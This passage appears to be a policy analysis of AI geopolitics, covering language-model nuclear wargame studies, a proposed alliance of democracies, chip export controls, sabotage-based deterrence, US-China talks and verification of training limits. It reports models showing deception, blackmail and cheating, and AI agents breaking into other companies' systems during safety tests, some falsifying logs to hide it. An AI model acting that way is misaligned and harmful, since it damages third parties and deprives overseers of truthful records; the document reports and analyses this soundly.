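Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents, in which the software escalated a move that was already extreme. Gemini chose all-out war once. No model made a concession, even when it was losing, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

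Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint with a simpler design. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, about half of them crises that might escalate, and asked them to choose one option from a short list. In the crises, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. The models threatened nuclear force more often, 8 to 22 per cent of the time depending on the model.

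Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If every decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it at least once. The rest of the difference probably comes from the setting, since Payne's models played to win against an opponent that struck back.

The models also gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once wouldn't know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent) than when advising the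 United States (10 per cent), though some of this difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

These rates don't predict what governments would do. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial, and some pushed players towards escalation by telling them that the opportunity might not come again or that the game would end on a certain turn. Real leaders can consult allies, negotiate privately or wait for better information, which Jensen and colleagues left off their list. Neither study had people play the same scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in an earlier US-China wargame, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

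Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Models are more likely to influence those decisions by shaping the assessments and options that leaders receive. A better way to test that influence would be to give experienced officials the same simulated crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their choices.

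## Proposals for an alliance of democracies

Democracies that expect a race for powerful AI could pool their chips, models and armed forces. Amodei proposed this in 2024 and published a fuller plan in June 2026. No government has adopted the whole plan. The closest existing arrangement is Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on the supply chains behind AI. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. But its members don't promise to defend one another, and several are not democracies.

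### From CoCom to the entente

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to agree on a list of goods that none of them would freely sell to the Soviet bloc. Each government enforced the list at home. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling machines and controls that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba's contract was worth about $17 million, a tiny sum compared with what the whole alliance had to spend on hunting submarines.

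Proposals for a technology alliance reappeared around 2020. Britain suggested that ten democracies develop alternatives to Huawei's 5G equipment, and Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine proposed a "T-12" of technologically advanced democracies. Governments set up forums and joint research, but no alliance with binding duties. Amodei thanks Fontaine for commenting on drafts of the 2026 plan.

Amodei called such a coalition an "entente" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy or peace by itself, so he thought much depended on who had the lead. He wanted democracies to secure the supply chain, scale up their AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share its other benefits with countries that supported it. He compared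 this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hoped that even the strongest adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

In a footnote, Amodei wrote that the strategy roughly matched a forthcoming RAND paper titled "entente strategy". RAND's name lends the strategy little support, because RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title and some of its researchers have since taken a different direction. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calls for a global security architecture that keeps competing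 powers stable.

In the 2026 version, Amodei drops "scaling quickly" from the list of aims and replaces military superiority with mutual defence. He adds common safety rules and makes safeguards against repression a condition of membership. He still wants the coalition to contain and outcompete governments that remain committed to repression.

### What members would give and get

Amodei describes the parts of the coalition as principles and goals. He proposes no voting rule, inspectors or penalties, so each part depends on members finding it worthwhile. The last column of the table is an inference from members' incentives.

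| Part of the plan | A member gives | A member gets | Why it might defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chips and equipment | Its own products, even when they are scarce | Supplies from other members | Its own companies want them first |
| Denial to rivals | Sales to China | A longer lead over China | It loses the sales, while everyone shares the lead |
| Common safety rules | Some freedom to set its own rules | Tests that other members accept | Looser rules attract AI companies |
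| Mutual defence | Intelligence, drones and secure computing power | Protection it could not afford alone | It doesn't want to join a distant war |
| Shared benefits | Some control over trade and approvals | Faster access to new drugs and other products | Its own industries want protection |
| Safeguards at home | Some powers of surveillance and force | Protection for its citizens and trust abroad | A government in trouble wants those powers |
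| Growing membership | Part of its influence | A larger market and fewer outside suppliers | New members may compete with it or leak secrets |

The incentive to break a sales ban grows as more members obey it. Suppose three countries make interchangeable machines, and each sells China $2 billion worth a year. If two stop, the third can take over their orders and sell $6 billion worth, while China loses nothing. A ban is much easier to maintain when only one company makes the product. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, so no other member could replace it. But China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, mostly of older machines. A wider ban that covered those machines would cost the Netherlands far more than most members, and Amodei doesn't say whether the others would compensate it.

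The safety rules would require independent tests of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government could block a model that failed. Companies would benefit from passing one set of tests instead of a different set in each country. But if one member accepted models that another had blocked, companies could launch them there. Members could prevent this by closing their markets to any model that had not passed the common tests.

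Mutual defence is the least defined part of the plan. Members would together produce enough drones, cyber defences and computing power for classified work, and they would share intelligence gathered with AI. The plan doesn't specify whether an attack on one member would oblige the others to fight. It also doesn't cover wars that a member starts, although the other members would have to decide whether to keep supplying that member with drones and targeting data.

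Each new member makes the coalition more attractive by adding customers, factories or minerals, but it is also another place where a rival could steal a model or divert a shipment of chips. If each member had an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 40 per cent with ten members and 72 per cent with 25. Members could limit the damage by giving newcomers access to chips but not to the parameters of the best models.

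### Export controls along the chip supply chain

An advanced AI chip depends on suppliers in several countries, and governments can impose controls at each stage:

1. Design: companies such as Nvidia design the chip with specialised software, most of it from three suppliers with large American operations.
2. Equipment: ASML supplies extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print tiny circuit patterns with light of very short wavelength. American and Japanese companies make many of the other machines.
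3. Manufacture: Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI processors.
4. Memory: two South Korean companies and one American company supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.
5. Use: data-centre operators install the chips and may rent them to customers abroad.

A ban on finished chips has an effect within months, but it is relatively easy to evade because a small shipment can be worth millions of dollars. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus and needs the supplier's engineers to install and maintain it, so smuggling one is close to impossible. A ban on equipment works more slowly, since factories can keep using the machines they already have.

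Without EUV, a factory can print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, but every extra exposure adds cost and another chance of error. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chip has ten critical layers and each exposure succeeds on 98 per cent of chips. With one exposure per layer, 82 per cent of the chips work. With four per layer, only 45 per cent do. The factory then gets little more than half as many good chips from the same number of wafers, so a ban can limit quantity even after a rival has learned to make a good chip.

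The United States also applies its rules abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, a factory in another country may need an American licence to sell a chip made with American technology. This gives Washington influence over nearly every advanced chip factory, but allies' companies can lose sales because of a decision their own governments did not make. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023, after American pressure.

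### Effects and evasion

Amodei calls export controls a major contributor to the American lead in AI. However, the lead already existed when broad controls began in October 2022, and nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done without them. The best evidence that the controls had an effect comes from those companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The projection that Huawei will supply only a few per cent as much processing power as Nvidia fits his account.

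There is also good evidence of evasion. In 2024, analysts found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI product, although Huawei was under American sanctions. An intermediary had apparently ordered it, and researchers later estimated that TSMC had made more than 2 million such processors. Fontaine's think tank, the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also legally rent chips in other countries, as long as the rules don't cover remote use.

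Smuggling weakens controls but does not cancel their effect. Suppose a country owns 100 units of computing power and would buy another 100 each year. After three years, it would have 400. If controls cut its purchases to 20 a year, it would have 160, and smuggling another 20 a year would raise that to 220. Suppose also that each year, better methods let developers do three times as much with the same chips. Controls would then delay the capability the country would otherwise have had after three years by about nine months, or by just under six months with smuggling. In this example, smuggling removes more than a third of the delay. Whether the remaining months matter depends on how quickly the leader can put its models to military use.

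Controls can also encourage the rival to build its own supply chain. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. China had been investing heavily in its chip industry long before the 2022 controls, but they gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers they had previously avoided.

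American policy has been inconsistent as well. In April 2025, Washington restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. That summer it agreed to allow them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. It is hard to ask a Dutch or Japanese company to give up Chinese customers while an American one regains them. Amodei supports two bills in Congress that would make the policy stricter. MATCH aims to bring allies' equipment controls into line with American ones, and OVERWATCH would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips.

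### AUKUS, NATO and Pax Silica

AUKUS has the closest cooperation on military technology but only three members: Australia, Britain and the United States. Its first pillar covers nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other technologies, including AI, quantum technology and undersea sensors. In 2023, the three announced that they would use common AI software on their patrol aircraft to process data from each other's sonar buoys. The 2026 swarm trial on Salisbury Plain was also part of AUKUS. Since September 2024, approved companies have been able to trade many defence goods among the three countries without an American licence, but a list of excluded technologies remains. A larger coalition would probably need a longer list, since these three still keep one despite having exchanged intelligence for decades before AUKUS.

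NATO's members have already promised to defend one another, though the treaty lets each choose the action "it deems necessary" after an attack. The alliance adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. It runs an accelerator for defence start-ups, has a €1 billion innovation fund that 24 of its 32 members support, and has bought its own version of Maven. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are not members, so NATO cannot control the chip supply chain by itself. Its treaty also has no procedure for expelling a member that becomes a dictatorship.

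Pax Silica comes closest to Amodei's plan for supply chains. Its aims include reducing dependence on coercive suppliers, protecting sensitive technologies and coordinating investment in minerals, energy, chips and data centres (Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026)). The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration in December 2025. Ten more countries joined in a single week in June 2026 (MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026)), and the EU signed that month too (the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). In November, the United States, India and eight other countries signed a further declaration that treats protecting these supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations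 Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)).

Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, announced a system called Pax Pass that will speed up customs checks for members' AI goods passing through Panama. But Pax Silica's approach to regulation departs from Amodei's plan. In a separate statement on AI, 35 countries endorsed policies that favour growth over strict rules. Helberg said that governments should not view AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", as The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports. A coalition with those policies could share chips but would have little basis for blocking an unsafe model.

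Taiwan's position is a further weakness, because an alliance built around advanced chips would depend on a territory that it might be unable to admit or promise to defend. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* records that Taiwan attended the founding as a guest, and it was not on The National's list of members in June. Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, which makes its formal membership difficult.

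### Why allies struggle to share military AI

Even a willing coalition would find it hard to fight as one force. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, examines the practical obstacles, the first of which is unequal capability. During NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, a handful of allies carried out most of the campaign because many members had few precision-guided weapons or lacked the training to use them. AI could widen such gaps, because members that can't run the software can't share the work. Since 2020, open-weight models have made it cheaper to catch up in software, but not in drones, sensors or secure data centres.

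The second obstacle is sharing data. Allies usually share finished intelligence, such as a report that a missile site is active, but training a recognition model requires the original images or signals, often thousands of them. These can reveal exactly what a sensor can detect. Governments also fear that an ally will use the data for another purpose. Turkey may have used intelligence meant for the fight against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria. Allies could partly avoid these problems by training a shared model in each country and exchanging only the changes to its parameters. Those changes can still reveal something about the data, and if an opponent corrupted one member's data, the errors would spread to every member through the shared model.

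The need to act quickly also makes joint decisions harder. In the earlier example, a missile launcher could be anywhere within 314 square kilometres 15 minutes after its last sighting. If allies took another 45 minutes to agree on a strike, the area would grow to about 5,000 square kilometres. They can save time by agreeing on rules in advance, as NATO does for fighters that intercept unidentified aircraft. But those rules may not fit an unexpected case, and a government may refuse to let an allied commander start a war on its behalf.

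Public opinion differs too. In surveys cited in the article, 72 per cent of Germans and 74 per cent of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. In a 2018 survey, 13 per cent of respondents in Japan said they trusted AI, compared with 43 per cent in Turkey. These surveys predate the war in Ukraine and the spread of chatbots, so opinion may have changed a great deal. Still, differences like these might lead two allies to disagree about whether to act on the same software's warning, or whether to let autonomous drones operate from their territory.

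### The danger of losing control

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety group at MIT, thinks the coalition would be racing towards something nobody can control. In *The Hopium Wars*, his 2024 reply to Amodei, he distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes. He expects developers to build AI that matches people at essentially all mental work before they know how to control it. He also expects that if democracies hurry, China will too, and both will neglect safety.

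Tegmark challenges AI companies to publish a plan for controlling such a system. He argues that a company with a plan should want its rivals to use it, because losing the race would be better than letting a rival's uncontrolled system take over. So he would not believe a company that claimed to have a secret plan. This is a good reason to doubt that a company is keeping a complete solution to itself. The argument is weaker against partial methods, which companies do publish and which might together reduce the risk.

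Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), acknowledges that models have shown deception, blackmail and cheating, and calls loss of control a real risk. But it rejects the claim that powerful models will inevitably seek power. Amodei argues that this claim assumes a model pursues one narrow goal, while Anthropic's research suggests that models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from. This is a reason to doubt that disaster is certain, but not to consider it unlikely, since some humanlike motives are dangerous too.

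The two men also fear different outcomes. A reader commenting under Tegmark's essay identified the main question as whether permanent authoritarian rule is more or less dangerous than losing control of AI. Nobody has reliable figures for the chances of either, but if, for example, the coalition's race raised the chance of losing control from 5 to 15 per cent and lowered the chance of permanent tyranny from 20 to 10 per cent, the total chance of disaster would stay at 25 per cent and the choice would depend only on which disaster is worse.

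The mandatory tests in the 2026 plan partly answer the objection, because they would let governments stop a dangerous model. But the coalition would also have to accept the resulting delay. If it were six months ahead and a model that failed a test took eight months to fix, members would be under heavy pressure to release the model anyway. A larger lead would help only if they had agreed beforehand to use it for safety work, and the plan contains no such commitment.

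### China's response and the risk of provocation

Amodei wants to make staying outside the coalition "less and less attractive". Chinese leaders could reasonably see this as an attempt to keep China permanently weaker. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The proposal lets Beijing present itself as open to countries that Washington excludes, although China also restricts technology exports.

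China's restrictions on rare earth exports are a more direct response. China refines around nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which are used in the strong magnets in drone motors. It announced sweeping new export rules for them in October 2025, then suspended the rules for a year after Xi met Trump. Pax Silica could reduce dependence on China by paying for mines and refineries elsewhere, but those take years to build. Until then, each side can damage the other's supply chain, which may discourage both from escalating.

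The danger is greatest around Taiwan. If China can buy TSMC's best chips, it has a reason to keep TSMC's factories safe. The more completely export controls cut China off from those chips, the less it would lose if a war destroyed the factories, which the coalition depends on. Chinese leaders have many other reasons to want or avoid a war over Taiwan, so this incentive may not be decisive.

Supporters can reply that restraint might achieve nothing. China adopted its national AI plan in 2017, five years before the broad chip controls, and would probably continue with it if the controls ended. Rivals could also join the coalition, and Amodei hopes that every country eventually will. As it stands, that offer has little value for Beijing, because members must reject AI-powered repression and the Chinese Communist Party relies on extensive surveillance and censorship to stay in power. A narrower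 agreement on dangerous models would require less of China than membership.

### Who belongs and who leads

NATO's founders in 1949 included Portugal, then a dictatorship, because the others wanted access to bases in the Azores. By June 2026, Pax Silica had similarly admitted Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, none of which is a democracy. The UAE offers money, energy and sites for data centres, and wants advanced American chips in return, as Varghese reports in *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains*. If the UAE's government used those chips to monitor its population, the coalition would be aiding the kind of repression it was supposed to prevent.

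India is a harder case because it holds competitive elections, but the V-Dem Institute in Sweden classifies it as an electoral autocracy. A strict membership rule might exclude the world's most populous country, while a loose one would make "democracy" mean very little. Amodei proposes starting with like-minded democracies and later admitting others that meet the coalition's standards. This is more practical than a fixed list, but somebody must judge whether each applicant qualifies. He also wants every state to keep full authority over its own affairs, which would make it difficult to inspect a member's police or intelligence service.

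Many countries don't want to choose a side. India and the UAE also belong to BRICS, which includes China and Russia. In July 2025, BRICS leaders called for the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026 as it was repairing relations with Washington after a turbulent year, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026). India and the UAE can gain from cooperating with both sides, so the coalition shouldn't count on them to deny technology to China.

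Doubts about American leadership are just as serious. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while strengthening an aggressive American government. Prospective members have more specific reasons to worry. In March 2025, Washington stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to put pressure on its government. In January 2026, Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs because they opposed his plans for Greenland, then withdrew the threat. The Elcano Royal Institute says the US National Security Strategy treats a divided Europe as easier to manage.

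Yet six of those eight countries were on Pax Silica's membership list by June. They may have decided that they need American chips and protection despite the threats, or that signing a declaration commits them to little. Relying on American data centres for air defence or targeting would be riskier, because Washington could switch off access during a dispute. Members could reduce that risk by keeping chips, model parameters and trained staff on their own territory. The Netherlands could also withhold EUV machines in return, since it has a monopoly on them, and South Korea could withhold memory chips, although a coalition whose members threaten one another with shortages would not last long.

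### Abuse by members' own governments

A democratic government could use the coalition's AI against its own people. Soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, but a drone force might obey whoever controls its software. Amodei proposes that a court or legal panel be able to switch off autonomous weapons, or that developers train the weapons to respond to lawful oversight. He would also ban the use of these weapons inside the United States, stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk to avoid legal limits, and ensure that people facing government action have access to AI as capable as the government's.

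The off switch shows how hard such safeguards are to design. If the switch needs a working radio link, jamming can disable it. If it works everywhere, an enemy who steals the codes could shut down the force during a war. Requiring several officials to act together would make theft harder but would slow a legitimate shutdown. A president willing to ignore a court could also order technicians to remove the switch, so it protects citizens only if the technicians refuse.

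Amodei's list also contains proposals for American law, which the United States would have to pass before it could credibly require the same of other countries. The government has instead blacklisted his company after a dispute over two of these issues, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

Cooperation could create a new way around the law, since one member might collect data on another's citizens and pass it back. In 2015, a British tribunal ruled that the rules for British intelligence to receive communications data from the National Security Agency had been unlawful until December 2014, because the government had kept the safeguards secret. A ban on domestic surveillance would therefore have to cover data from allies as well as data that a government's own agencies collect or buy.

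## Alternatives to an alliance of democracies

A coalition of democracies would leave China outside and still competing. Other proposals deal with China directly. States could threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to giving one state dominance, agree to restrain their own development, or build the most powerful systems jointly. All of these depend on how much one state can find out about another's data centres.

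### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can keep one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that rushes to build superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it loses control of the system, everyone may suffer, and if it keeps control, it can dictate terms to the rest. Rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project early, and a government that expects this has less reason to start one. Both sides would know the steps of escalation in advance:

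1. Spies watch the developers and their data centres.
2. Covert sabotage slows or spoils the training of a model.
3. Open cyberattacks disrupt a data centre or its power supply.
4. Physical attacks destroy the buildings.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The plan appeals mainly because it needs no treaty and little trust. Governments only have to recognise that their data centres are vulnerable, which Hendrycks and colleagues think they already are. Putting a very large one underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.

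The clearest trigger for sabotage would be what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Their example is 10,000 copies of a model, each working 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast overall, a decade of development would take a year.

If AI systems improve themselves that quickly, a rival has little time to discover it and decide what to do. Satellite images show the size of a data centre and its cooling equipment, but not whether its chips are designing new models or serving customers. Jason Ross Arnold raised this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state may miss a real breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary project for one and start a conflict.

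Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can work without perfect information and that fully automated AI research is a workable red line. AI companies employ thousands of people and are probably easy to spy on, which supports their case for now, but the case is weaker for a project on a classified network. Automation also tends to arrive gradually, so two governments could honestly disagree about whether one of them had crossed the line.

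Sabotage may also achieve less than the threat implies. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a crash sets them back only to the last good copy. Damage to buildings lasts longer, but an attacker who is seven months behind and delays a project by three months is still four months behind and has to strike again. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged roughly 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them and went on to enrich far more uranium. Covert sabotage also works best when the victim blames a technical fault, but then the victim has no reason to feel deterred.

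The threat also seems unlikely to stay below war. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the nuclear comparison in 2025. MAIM is closer to preventive war than to mutual assured destruction, because a state threatens to strike first to stop a rival from gaining a capability, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. This suggests that a government may well accept a rival's new weapon rather than risk a war to prevent it.

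Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centres far from cities and using cyberattacks before missiles to reduce the danger. These measures would save lives in an attack but might also make one easier to order. Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer, so a rival following the strategy he proposed might want to sabotage the work he now leads. In an essay on 22 November 2026, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are (quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

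### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Chinese and American leaders discussed an emergency channel for AI in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and raised export controls instead. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally regards American proposals for limits as a trap. The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

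On 20 September, American officials proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Later that week, after Xi visited Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for such incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI" for AI.

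Neither text defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the word covers a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer the call. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments first need rules that make companies report serious incidents at home, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. People close to the Chinese negotiators wanted to go further, with deadlines and consequences for failing to report, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster.

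Suppose an AI agent from an American company breaks into the control system of a Chinese power grid. Washington could call to say it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The call would calm Beijing only if it came with evidence, such as the agent's logs, and those might reveal how the model works or which other systems it had entered. A channel for such calls is still worth having, because a quick warning could help the other side limit the damage.

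Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in talks with China, said in a November speech that the two countries would exchange methods for testing models before release. He made no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions.

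That understanding appears in no joint written statement. China's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, and Washington hasn't explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). If approving the operation is enough, the United States would not have to change its existing policy on autonomous weapons. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

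Trump called minimal safeguards a good thing, but said he and Xi had not discussed what they would be (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). Back in Washington, he said the two countries could develop safeguards together, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

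The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about accidents, which is much easier than limiting what either can build. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, gave one reason at a panel discussion reported by VOA: the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each still expects to gain from racing.

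### Calls to slow the frontier

Amodei's position changed during 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he considered a substantial slowdown unworkable because authoritarian states would carry on. He was sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, except possibly to prevent biological attacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for others.

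The two essays are easier to reconcile if he wants democracies to negotiate from strength, since he already hoped in 2024 that their adversaries would eventually stop competing. But events had also made the danger more concrete. By September, as LB.ua noted, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during safety tests. In the best-known case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide it.

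Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and also promised to admit evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but his administration signed a voluntary accord with six American technology companies on 29 September. The companies have since promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to agree on minimum technical controls by 31 January 2027 (Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*). These steps may catch an unsafe model, but they don't limit how fast anyone develops new ones.

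A country that slowed down alone would use up its lead. If American companies were seven months ahead and worked at half speed for a year while Chinese ones continued at full speed, the lead would shrink to one month. It might shrink less if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances. If both countries slowed down, the lead would be preserved. That suits Washington better than Beijing, so China would probably want something in return, such as access to chips.

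### What inspectors could count

An agreement to limit AI training would be easiest to check through hardware. The largest data centres need as much electricity as a city, and satellites can see their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Advanced chips come from a few factories, so governments could register each one at the start and require owners to report every sale or move. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest sealed cameras inside data centres to show that registered chips are still there.

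The chips could help to verify their location. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a message from a known location within 2 milliseconds, it can be at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. Several such measurements usually show which country a chip is in.

Even a small share of unregistered chips could defeat a limit, however. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that smuggling would supply 7 per cent of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and rented data centres abroad nearly a third (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). The United States has since tightened its rules on both. If the total were equivalent to a million chips, 70,000 of them would be smuggled. Suppose an agreement limits each training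 run to 10^26 calculations, and a chip performs 10^15 calculations a second but achieves only 40 per cent of that in practice. The smuggled chips could then reach the limit in:

10^26 / (70,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or about 41 days

At a single site, those chips would draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, and a load that large is hard to hide. If they were spread over ten sites, each site could pass for an ordinary data centre, but slower connections between the sites would make training less efficient.

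Inspectors would also have to find out what the registered chips are doing. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could repeat short stretches of the declared training and check whether the fingerprints match. This is harder now that developers improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems, which uses chips in much the same way as serving customers. Any limit would also need regular revision. If better methods let developers do three times as much with the same chips each year, then in two years they could match a run that takes 10^26 calculations today with about a ninth as many.

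Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems to inspect a company's code on site and report only whether the company complied, which would protect its secrets. But both governments would have to trust these systems, and each would suspect the other of tampering with them.

### What would stay hidden

A limit on training does little about models that already exist. A compressed frontier model fits on an ordinary storage drive, so a state could hand over one copy and keep another. Small models for drones need far too little computing power to fall under any plausible limit. The drones' owner can also change their rules for attacking after an inspection.

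Secret codebreaking is even harder to detect. Anthropic's attack on HAWK used $100,000 worth of computing, which a data centre that does $10 billion worth a year could complete in about five minutes. An inspector who saw every chip working normally would have no reason to suspect anything.

Reassurances about AI's threat to encryption are equally hard to check. When the White House met the companies in its accord, they reaffirmed that recent AI discoveries pose no immediate and widespread threat to current encryption. Outside cryptographers can test any attack that a company publishes, but nobody outside the company can confirm that it has no unpublished ones.

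An agreement could cover very large training runs before it covered particular military uses. Limiting the most capable models would also slow the development of codebreaking and planning tools built on them. Defenders can protect themselves against uses that nobody can inspect, even without an agreement, by replacing weak encryption and preparing for drone attacks.

### An Intelsat for AI

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest learning from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Eleven countries founded it in 1964 under American leadership and shared the costs, ownership and use of the system.

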